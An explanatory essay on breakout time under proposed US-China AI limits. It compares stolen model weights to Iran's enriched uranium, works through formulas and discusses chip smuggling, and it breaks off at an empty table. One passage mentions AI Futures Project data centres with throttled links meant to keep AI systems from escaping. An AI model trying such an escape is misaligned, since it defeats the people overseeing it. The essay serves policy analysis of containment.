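# Breakout time under AI agreements when frontier model weights can be stolen

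## Breakout time, model weights and the AI limits now proposed

Breakout time is how long a party to an agreement would need to reach a forbidden capability after deciding to break the agreement. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for a breakout time of at least a year for building a bomb. Some researchers now propose limits on artificial intelligence that would work similarly.

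Stolen AI models make breakout time harder to estimate. Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may build an AI model stronger than the best one that exists today. The capability they fear lies above this permitted level, such as an AI that can build much stronger AI without human help. Inspectors count the chips, companies stop training stronger models, and each government estimates that a covert project (a hidden AI programme run in breach of the agreement) would need several years to reach that capability. Then someone copies the best permitted model and passes it to such a project. The chip count and the cap are unchanged, but the project no longer has to build a model of the permitted level itself. It only has to cover the distance between that level and the forbidden capability. How much of the several years does that leave, and can the other parties still find and stop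 the project in time?

A government whose own companies built the best model has little reason to steal it. Theft shortens breakout time mainly for parties to an agreement that are further behind, and for states or groups that never signed it.

### What a thief gets

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. The largest models have trillions of them. To train a model, a developer starts with random weights, feeds the model trillions of words of text and has it guess each next word. After every batch of guesses, an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the guesses better. Later rounds of training replace plain text with worked problems or tasks that a computer can mark, but the principle is the same. Whatever the model has learned by the end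 is stored in its weights.

Anyone who copies a model's weights and has the chips to run them has the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and the copy works as well as the original. A nuclear inspector can discover that uranium is missing by weighing the stock, but a company whose weights have been stolen still has all of them, so it must look for the theft in access logs and network traffic. Nor can anyone reliably take the weights back, since recovering one copy doesn't show whether others exist.

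Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, leaves the weights unchanged. The model takes in a question and computes an answer, one word fragment at a time. By a common rule of thumb, this takes about two arithmetic operations per fragment for each weight in use, and training takes about six. Training costs far more than answering a question because a training run may need many trillions of fragments, while an answer may need only a few thousand. So a developer spends an enormous sum once to find the weights, then a small sum each time somebody uses them. A thief avoids the first expense but still needs chips to run the model at scale, and more chips to train the stolen weights into a stronger model.

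Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one step of arithmetic by a computer. Raw FLOP are a poor guide to what a model can do, though, because developers keep finding better algorithms that get the same result from less arithmetic. Effective compute corrects for this:

effective compute = training FLOP × efficiency of the algorithms, relative to a fixed reference date

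*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If the trend holds, algorithms in January 2027 will be 3 × 3 = 9 times as efficient as those in January 2025. A developer who then uses 10^24 FLOP for training will get 9 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, meaning the model will be roughly as good as one trained with that many FLOP two years earlier.

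Effective compute is a crude measure because it reduces everything a model can do to one number and assumes smooth progress, when actual progress has been uneven. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone gave about a sevenfold saving, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. Still, the measure allows a stolen model and a stock of hidden chips to be compared on the same scale. It also shows that any limit set in plain FLOP becomes looser as algorithms improve. At a threefold gain each year, a fixed limit allows 243 times as much effective compute after five years.

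### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a paper containing a complete draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt could last for decades. A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement, and either country could veto the decisions of its technical staff.

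The draft sets its main limits in FLOP. Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers must submit their code and data beforehand, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10^24, the draft bans training except for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The 10^24 limit is low; training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a level at which they expect models to be harmless with current algorithms, and left some room for the algorithms to improve. They describe their figures as guesses that need more study.

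Existing models would stay in use. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and made the weights of many publicly downloadable, so a ban on using them could not work. The draft caps further training of such models at 10^23 FLOP. A lawful owner could therefore adapt an old model but not make it much stronger. A covert project with a stolen model would ignore the cap, and only inspectors or a shortage of chips would hold it back.

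Most of the draft's provisions therefore concern chips. The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip that performs about 10^15 operations per second. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find their clusters, move them and submit a register, which they would then update at least every 90 days. The choice of 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they complete a training run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years for one of 10^24. At 40% of full speed, a more realistic rate, the larger run takes five years.

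The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because they increase the effective compute of a given cluster. Scher and colleagues argue that without such restrictions, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch would shrink by a factor of three each year, until it was the size of an ordinary home computer.

In the draft's commentary, "breakout" means an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in a few places partly so that other governments can watch for a breakout and, if necessary, disable the chips. They acknowledge that because the chips would still exist, a country that decided to violate the agreement might move fast, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties had scrapped their chips and the supply chain behind them. They accept the shorter breakout time so that people can keep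 using today's AI, and they rely on verification and enforcement to compensate for it.

The draft restricts training but leaves inference largely unregulated. Scher and colleagues think this is enough only if the halt begins before anyone has trained a model that can do a large part of AI research. Once such a model exists, an agreement also has to govern inference, which would require more intrusive inspection. A covert project that stole such a model could use it to develop better algorithms before starting any large training run.

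### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes an agreement that would let AI advance slowly. Its Plan A, released in July 2026, is a year-by-year story of how the world might reach superintelligence safely in 2040. The plan centres on a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, a phrase quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026). In a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox describe the deal as a ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.

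The blog essay *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the text, describes the steps. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the power use of large data centres, and move nearly all of them to sites that each side can audit. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s, the companies pause at about the level of the most gifted human experts and use those models to work on making stronger AI safe. Development towards superintelligence resumes in 2040.

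The planners would raise the ceiling partly because agreements decay. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the Iran deal lasted a much shorter time. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, which makes cheating easier. The planners also assume that a determined cheat could keep a small share of its chips hidden, perhaps 1.5%, and would eventually make progress with them. Breakout time thus limits how long the scheme can last, and anything that shortens it, including theft, makes the timetable harder to keep.

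Plan A would keep only model weights secret. Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. This openness would also make the weights more valuable, because if every laboratory can read the leader's methods, the leader's remaining advantage is mostly its weights and chips. *Introducing Plan A* describes data centres where the outside connections are so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and where guards search people for storage drives. These measures are meant to keep AI systems from escaping, but they would also hinder a human thief. However, the plan places these data centres in the 2030s, and their security would not help with a model that somebody copied before they existed.

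Critics have doubted the plan's politics more than its engineering. A Semafor columnist wrote that it reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside self-interest for the sake of humanity. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would actually be good, even if the audience probably won't listen.

### A cap set by breakout time

In the MIRI draft and in Plan A, the parties agree on limits, and the breakout time follows from them. Under a September 2026 proposal, the parties would first choose a breakout time, with a suggested minimum of two to three years, and then set the cap low enough to secure it. A harmless model could still be above the cap if a skilled and well-funded team could get from it to a dangerous one too quickly.

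The argument is that a good AI model helps its owners build a better one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does nothing to speed up enriching the other half. Progress should therefore speed up as a project nears the forbidden capability, so a cap four fifths of the way there would leave much less than a fifth of the total time. Limits on chips are a second control. Parties that want to keep using a stronger model can hold breakout time steady by allowing everyone fewer chips.

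The supervising authority could also lower this cap. If someone published a much more efficient algorithm, breakout time would suddenly shrink, and the authority could respond by ordering companies to delete their strongest models. Theft undermines this remedy in particular, because deletion lowers everyone's starting point only if every copy is deleted. A thief who took the weights a month earlier would still have them after all the law-abiding parties had deleted theirs. Models whose weights are already public also limit how far deletion can lower the starting point, but everyone knows how capable those models are.

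### Where diplomacy stands

At the start of December 2026, no international agreement limits the capability of frontier AI, the most advanced models of the day, or the computing power used for it. The United States and China have begun to discuss the subject. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took the first step at the White House in late September by agreeing to a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November. The two governments also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The official statements, reprinted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". Trump uses the term as a new name for AI in general, so it does not show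 that the talks concern superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

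Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after Washington had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and talked about superintelligence without discussing what the word means. The most specific result came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government had explained how that would work in practice by 28 November, when Udinmwen (2026) reported on the understanding in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The commitments announced so far include neither a cap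 on capability nor a register of chips, and any calculation of breakout time would have to start from both.

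## How breakout time was calculated in the Iran nuclear deal

Diplomats negotiating with Iran could work from a clear limit and a verified count of the machines that enrich uranium. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to restrict its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would measure Iran's uranium and count its enrichment machines. With those figures and a formula from physics, anyone could estimate how soon Iran might have enough material for a bomb.

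Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (variety of atom) that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Many power reactors run on uranium with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while a bomb needs about 90%. To enrich uranium, engineers turn it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges, which push the heavier molecules outwards. Each centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so the gas has to pass through long chains of them.

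Iran's breakout time at the start of the talks was a matter of weeks, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), and the American negotiators had instructions to extend it to one year and keep it there for at least a decade. Under the deal, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, for ten years. For fifteen years it could not enrich beyond 3.67% or keep more than 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to that level. The negotiators could have reached the same breakout time with a different combination of limits, such as a larger stock and fewer centrifuges.

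### The calculation

For Iran, breakout meant having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, so the calculation starts with how much that is. Analysts usually used the IAEA's figure of 25 kg of uranium-235, which is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Suppose the centrifuges take in a mass F of feed and divide it into a mass P of enriched product and a mass T of depleted leftovers, or tails. The work is then

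work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Here p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, tails and feed. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture gets closer to pure in either isotope, so the formula measures how much more separated the isotopes are at the end than at the start. Because no uranium is lost, the masses satisfy F = P + T and F × f = P × p + T × t.

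If Iran starts with natural uranium (0.711%) and leaves 0.3% in the tails, each kilogram at 90% takes 218.25 kg of feed and leaves 217.25 kg of tails. The work per kilogram is

1 × 1.758 + 217.25 × 5.771 − 218.25 × 4.869 ≈ 193 units

A bomb's worth therefore takes 27.8 × 193, or about 5,360 units. A 2015 analysis from the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, put it at about 5,000.

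The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* derived an average output of 0.79 units a year for each IR-1 from production records at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. At that rate, 5,060 IR-1s would produce about 4,000 units a year.

Iran would not have to start from nothing, because the uranium it already holds has been through the centrifuges once. The 300 kg of gas that the deal allowed contains about 203 kg of uranium. By the same formula, each kilogram at 3.67% embodies 4.66 units of work, which makes about 945 in all. Subtracting this from the target and dividing by the yearly output gives the breakout time:

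(5,360 − 945) ÷ 4,000 ≈ 1.1 years, or a little over 13 months

A government could shorten this time by using more natural uranium. If it left 0.4% uranium-235 in the tails, it would need about a third more natural uranium for each kilogram of product, but the remaining work would fall to about 3,940 units and the time to just under 12 months, close to the official American estimate of 12 months.

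The Wisconsin Project also arrived at one year, but from different assumptions. It assumed that Iran could make a bomb with a 16 kg core, as in a design that Iraq worked on in the 1980s, and that producing the core would take about 4,000 units. It also left out the 300 kg stock, which roughly offset the effect of the smaller core. Including the stock while keeping the smaller core gives about nine months, so the one-year figure depended partly on how well Iran could design a bomb.

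### Why the stock mattered so much

Most of the work of enrichment comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If none of those 7 are lost, reaching 3.67% means removing about 809 of the 993 other atoms. Only 28 of the others remain at 20%, about 5 at 60%, and fewer than one at 90%. By the formula, reaching 3.67% takes 59% of the work needed to bring natural uranium to weapons grade, reaching 20% takes 89%, and reaching 60% takes 97%. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, gave similar proportions in The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-IAEA official to 'Post': Iran cutting nuclear breakout time by two months*. He said that taking a tonne of natural uranium to weapons grade requires 1,300 units of work, of which 800 to 900 are needed to reach 4% or 5%.

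A large stock of enriched uranium can therefore shorten breakout time more than adding many centrifuges. The Wisconsin Project calculated that the 5,060 permitted centrifuges would need a year to make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium, but only 2.9 months if Iran started with about 1,050 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.5%. In November 2015, before the limits took effect, Iran had 8,306 kg of this gas. Without the cap on the stock, breakout would have taken less than three months even with the cap on centrifuges.

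### The estimates from 2013 to 2025

Before an interim agreement in 2013, analysts put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. Iran then had more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges running and about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, nearly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Under the 2015 deal, the estimate rose to about 12 months, and the US director of national intelligence gave a similar assessment in January 2019. These figures come from *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), published by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supported the deal.

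The year of breakout time was due to shrink even if everyone kept to the terms. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told the Senate in 2015 that for ten years any serious effort to build a bomb would be slow and detectable. After that, he warned in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* (2015), Iran could install more productive centrifuges and become a major nuclear threat again. Once Iran's plan for those machines became public, the institute's *Iran’s Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) estimated that breakout time would be four months by the deal's thirteenth year.

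The deal began to break down in 2018, when Donald Trump withdrew the United States and restored sanctions. In May 2019 Iran began to exceed the deal's limits step by step. By June 2020 it had more than 1,000 kg of low-enriched uranium, and estimates of its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, a level no power reactor needs. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on 13 June 2025. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* noted that, by the agency's standard, this was enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

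Iran could have enriched its uranium stock to 90% in less than a month, according to the *Iran Nuclear Tracker September 2025 Quarterly Update* (2025) from JINSA, a Washington think tank that favours close security ties with Israel. The formula makes this plausible, because enriching 60% uranium into a single bomb's worth of 90% uranium, with tails at 20%, takes only about 62 units of work. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges that the deal allowed could do that in six days, plus the time needed to rearrange them.

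### Iran in 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the strikes had put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of operation and left "no identifiable route" to producing weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026.

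The IAEA cannot state the size, composition or location of Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Dawn reported in February that the agency and Western governments believe most of the uranium enriched to 60% survived. That month the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels near Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because in February 2021, more than four years before the first strikes, inspectors lost access to the workshops that make them.

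Inspectors have also not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told the IAEA about in June 2025. They had planned to visit on the day the bombing began. The agency's latest quarterly report, circulated on 13 November, says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while Trump threatens further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). At the agency's board meeting a week after the report was circulated, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

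Breakout time is now almost impossible to estimate. A hypothetical hidden plant with 500 advanced centrifuges, each doing 4 units of enrichment work a year, could make a bomb's worth of uranium in about 11 days if Iran can still reach its 60% uranium. The same plant would need 2.7 years if it had to start from natural uranium. The 4-unit figure is within the range of 3 to 5 that the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* gives for two of Iran's advanced models.

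### What the estimates left out

Once Iran had enough weapons-grade gas for a bomb, it would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble it with explosives and a detonator, and probably fit the result on a missile. Former American officials thought this could take about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 estimated six months for the material and about two years for a finished weapon. The Arms Control Association complains that people often mistake the time needed to produce the material for the time needed to build a weapon, which makes the danger look more immediate than it is. But the later steps are easier to hide than a hall full of centrifuges, so other governments had reason to treat production of the material as the point at which they must act.

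The calculation also assumed that Iran would use its known plants at full capacity, in view of inspectors. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would more probably use secret plants, a scenario known as a "sneak-out". Defense One points out that breakout would take much longer if Iran used only secret sites, because it could not draw on its declared machines and uranium. The published figure was therefore for the fastest route to a bomb, while the route the agencies thought more likely was slower but might go unnoticed. To guard against a sneak-out, the deal gave inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites.

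Experts also disagreed about how much each centrifuge could enrich. The Washington Institute put the IR-1's output at 0.75 to 1 unit of separative work a year. At the deal's limits, breakout would take 14 months at the lower figure and ten and a half at the higher. Another Washington Institute analysis explains that some sources count separative work in kilograms of uranium and others in kilograms of gas, which makes the same centrifuge look about 50% more productive. In 2009, Albright estimated that 3,000 IR-1s at Fordow, Iran's underground plant, could make a bomb's worth from natural uranium in about a year, while two analysts at the Federation of American Scientists estimated four years. At 0.79 units per machine a year, it would take a little over two years. The United States reportedly kept its own set of IR-1s to test its assumptions.

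Breakout time measures a government's capability and is weak evidence of its intentions. Iran's breakout time fell by at least half between May 2019 and June 2020, yet the State Department judged that month that Iran was not working on a weapon. Iran had announced each breach in advance, apparently to press the remaining parties for relief from sanctions.

### The dispute over the one-year target

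US Secretary of State John Kerry promised that a deal would lengthen Iran's breakout time from "about two months" to at least a year. In February 2015, five months before the deal was finalized, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* called this promise almost meaningless.

One of its objections was that a single bomb is a poor threshold. A country that has never tested a weapon would need at least one bomb to test and another to keep, and perhaps more in case a test failed. The Arms Control Association agreed, though it was on the other side of the debate. Under the deal's limits, a second bomb would have taken another 16 months because the first would have used up the stock.

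The institute also doubted that the limits would hold for the full year. If Iran only disconnected its surplus centrifuges, it could reconnect them, and Albright's group could not find a way to disable them that would take more than six months to reverse. The limit on the stock depended on Iran's constant cooperation, because working centrifuges keep producing enriched uranium and Iran would have to keep shipping the surplus abroad or converting it. Iran could stop converting it and claim that the conversion plant had broken down. By the time other governments were sure of a breakout, the stock would be well over the limit.

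Its most basic objection was that the extra time had no clear purpose. Bombing the plants would take a few weeks at most, and diplomats were unlikely to dissuade a government that was already racing for a bomb. Iran might even be more cautious if it expected an immediate attack. Gary Samore, a former White House arms control official, said the administration needed a one-year figure to sell the deal to Congress and America's allies.

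Kerry replied that more time to act is better than less. Albright argued that a short breakout time would leave military action as the only response, whereas a longer one gives other governments a chance to apply pressure first. The Arms Control Association added that no agreement could make breakout impossible, because Iran already had the knowledge and industry to build a bomb. The realistic aim was to make the attempt slower, less attractive and easier to detect. The final deal also partly addressed the concern about idle machines, since Iran had dismantled 4,112 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz by mid-November 2015.

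Later events gave each side some support. Iran let its stock grow past the limit, as the critics feared, but it did so openly and inspectors measured the increase. In June 2025 the attackers wrecked the known enrichment plants in only 12 days, so the critics were right that a strike doesn't need a year of warning. But the strikes left several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium unaccounted for, and inspectors have been unable to look for it since. A negotiated settlement, which does need time, might have removed the uranium as well as the centrifuges.

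### Enriched uranium and model weights

The Iran calculation carries over to AI fairly directly:

| Iran | An AI agreement |
|---|---|
| Enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | The forbidden capability |
| Centrifuges | AI chips |
| Separative work | Effective compute |
| Enriched stock | Weights of trained models |

The last row matters most when weights can be stolen. The Princeton physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser called low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work" (quoted by the Foreign Policy Research Institute). Weights store training compute in much the same way. A country that acquired 1,050 kg of low-enriched gas could cut its breakout time from a year to three months without adding a centrifuge. Similarly, a covert project that acquired a stolen model could save much of its work with the chips it already has. Destroying the project's chips would still leave it with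 the model, just as the strikes on Iran's centrifuges left the uranium unaccounted for.

Model weights differ from enriched uranium in two important ways. First, they can be copied. Iran could lengthen its breakout time by shipping part of its uranium abroad, but a project that sent a copy of its model abroad would still have the model, so its breakout time would not change. Second, extra copies do not add up as uranium does. Twice as much enriched uranium can make twice as many bombs, but two copies of a model store no more training than one. The relevant measure is therefore the strongest model a project has, regardless of how many copies it holds.

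The second difference is that a model can speed up work on its successor, whereas enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges run faster. Dividing the remaining work by a fixed yearly output therefore gives a sound answer for Iran but could overestimate the time an AI project needs.

Analysts estimating Iran's breakout time disagreed about centrifuges and bomb designs, but they all used the same formula for the enrichment work needed to produce a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. Nobody has an equivalent formula for the effective compute needed to build an AI that can improve AI without human help.

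## Estimating breakout time for an AI agreement before any theft

There is no agreed formula for the work required, so any estimate of breakout time for an AI agreement has to start with assumptions about which capability is forbidden, who is trying to reach it, what model that party starts from, how many chips it has and how fast its algorithms improve. The arithmetic is then short, and it shows which assumptions matter most.

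### The basic formula

Unlike the output of Iran's centrifuges, the output of an AI project grows over time, because better algorithms get more from the same chips. Let c be the number of operations that a project's chips perform in a year, and let g be the factor by which algorithms improve each year. Suppose the project waits t years after deciding to break out and then trains a model for one year. Relative to the algorithms available on the day of the decision, the run delivers c × g^t of effective compute. If the forbidden capability requires an amount E, the run is large enough when

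c × g^t ≥ E

Solving for t gives

t = ln(E ÷ c) ÷ ln(g)

breakout time = t + 1 year

Consider a hypothetical covert project with 100,000 H100-equivalents. All its numbers are assumptions for illustration. The chips run at 40% of top speed, so in a year they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP

The agreement permits models of up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, and the forbidden capability requires 5 × 10^29, a thousand times as much. The project's yearly output is 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP, about 1/396 of that requirement. Algorithms improve threefold each year, so the formula gives a wait of t ≈ 5.4 years and a breakout time of about 6.4 years.

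The project would spend most of that time waiting for algorithms to improve. If it started its run on the first day and used only that day's algorithms, the run would take 396 years. With a threefold yearly gain, the fastest plan is a run of about eleven months, which would finish less than two days sooner than a one-year run. If algorithms improved much faster, a shorter run that started later would save more time.

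The formula leaves out failed training runs, the months needed to collect and install chips, and any chips the project gains along the way. It also assumes that algorithms improve each year on their own, when the project has to invent, copy or steal the improvements. The largest uncertainty is the value of E.

### The forbidden capability

Proposals differ over what an agreement should prevent. The MIRI draft aims to prevent superintelligence. The September 2026 proposal, which would set the cap by breakout time, names two lesser dangers: an AI that can improve itself without human help, and an AI that could help someone carry out a biological attack. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, goes further and counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause such harm or to help build a system that would.

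A broader definition lowers E. In the example, a forbidden level of 5 × 10^28 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^29 cuts breakout time from 6.4 years to 4.3. At 5 × 10^27, ten times the permitted level, it falls to about 2.3 years. If an agreement forbids several capabilities, the estimate has to use the one that can be reached first. A model that can help design a virus may need much less training than one that can run an AI laboratory, and an estimate based on the laboratory model would then be far too long.

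The choice of threshold sometimes makes little difference. One reader of Plan A calculated that its covert project would surpass the best human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in 2044. On that timeline, nearly all the delay comes before the project reaches the lower threshold.

### Open and covert breakout

A government could break an agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and using every chip it has. In Plan A's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If one country held 50 million of them and used them all for one forbidden run at 40% of top speed, they would perform 6.3 × 10^29 operations a year. The run would reach the example's forbidden level in under ten months without any improvement in algorithms. Runs of roughly that size may be possible sooner. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues in *How big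 could an AI Manhattan Project get* that the US government could complete a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if it pooled private companies' chips and spent on the scale of the Apollo programme.

Other governments would see an open breakout almost at once, so preventing one depends on their ability to retaliate. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the full text of Plan A, describes the intended arrangement as "mutually assured compute destruction". In *Plan A*, a list of open research questions, Larsen (2026), one of the planners, cites Tom Davidson's objection that the plan adds "dry tinder", meaning chips that the rules keep out of the most dangerous research but that a government could quickly redirect if the rules collapsed.

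A covert project has only the chips it can hide, so it is slower than an open breakout but harder to notice, like a secret enrichment plant in Iran. The difference in time is much larger for AI, with the open breakout above taking under ten months and the example covert project more than six years. A single breakout time would therefore be misleading, and negotiators need separate estimates for declared and hidden chips.

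### The starting model

The example project starts with no model but can quickly reach the permitted level. Its chips can train a model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in just under five months, even with the algorithms available on the first day. The other 99.9% of the effective compute lies above the cap.

Projects can also get a better start without stealing anything. Some developers publish their weights. In September 2026, the breakout-time proposal's author estimated that the best of these public models were six to eight months behind the leading private ones. A project can also use distillation, which means training its own model on answers from a stronger one. The same author says this quickly and cheaply brings a competitor to within one or two generations of the frontier.

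Breakout time also depends on whether the agreement freezes each company at its current level or lets the others catch up with the leader. A freeze would leave the laggards with a longer breakout time. Plan A lets dozens of companies catch up. A critic of the plan argued that China would insist on this anyway, since it would be unlikely to agree to stay a year behind the United States for the length of a pause. An agreement that both countries would sign may therefore let either of them start a breakout from the leader's level.

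The starting point also depends on when the agreement begins. One member of the Plan A team is much more worried about covert projects if it begins after AI can automate programming, because a cheater would then start with a model that speeds up its own research. In the plan's scenario, the agreement begins about a year before AI reaches that point.

### How many chips a project could hide

The best evidence on hidden chips comes from smuggling into China, where the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

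Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. First, it added up the exported chips that prosecutors and journalists have reported as diverted or missing, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine tenths of them from two cases. It then scaled up that total to include undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% is detected. This gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gave about 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, though both methods involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI says it cannot tell from the available evidence whether the detection rate is nearer 10% or 80%.

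Smuggled chips are not necessarily available to a covert project. Many are spread among buyers who ordered a few hundred at a time, and selling them is legal inside China, so their owners have little reason to hide them from their own government. A covert project would have to gather them at a few sites without foreign intelligence agencies noticing. But Barnett points out that smuggled chips may lack the sales records inspectors would use to trace them. The 660,000 figure is therefore better evidence of how many chips can get past controls than of how many one project would have.

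Plan A's estimate is closer to what a breakout calculation needs. Its planners considered a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, against competent American enforcement. They estimated with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 1.5% hidden share in *Introducing Plan A* is slightly above that range. At one stage the planners' median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone would discover the project later. The covert project in their story has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the 200 million in the world. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the relevant capacity is in large data centres that governments could declare.

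The smuggling estimate, at 3% of world stock, is well above Plan A's range, but much of the difference may come from chips that investigators have already traced. If the reported cases are accurate and the chips did reach China, about 360,000 of the 660,000 remain untraced. That is a little over 1.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, close to Plan A's upper figure. This suggests that the lower part of Plan A's range depends on much better enforcement than in the past few years.

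Adding chips shortens breakout time less than one might expect. Doubling the example project's chips shortens it by only about seven and a half months, because algorithms that become three times as efficient each year take that long to double in efficiency. The project would need 5.0 years with Plan A's 500,000 chips and 4.0 years with 1.5 million.

### How fast algorithms improve

The example uses the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite as the historical trend, which is at the low end of published estimates. Barnett reports that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Over five years, a sixtyfold yearly gain multiplies effective compute by almost 800 million.

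The table gives the breakout time in years for the example's forbidden level. The first row is for the example project, and the other rows assume that one project has all the chips in the low, central and high smuggling estimates.

| H100-equivalents | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
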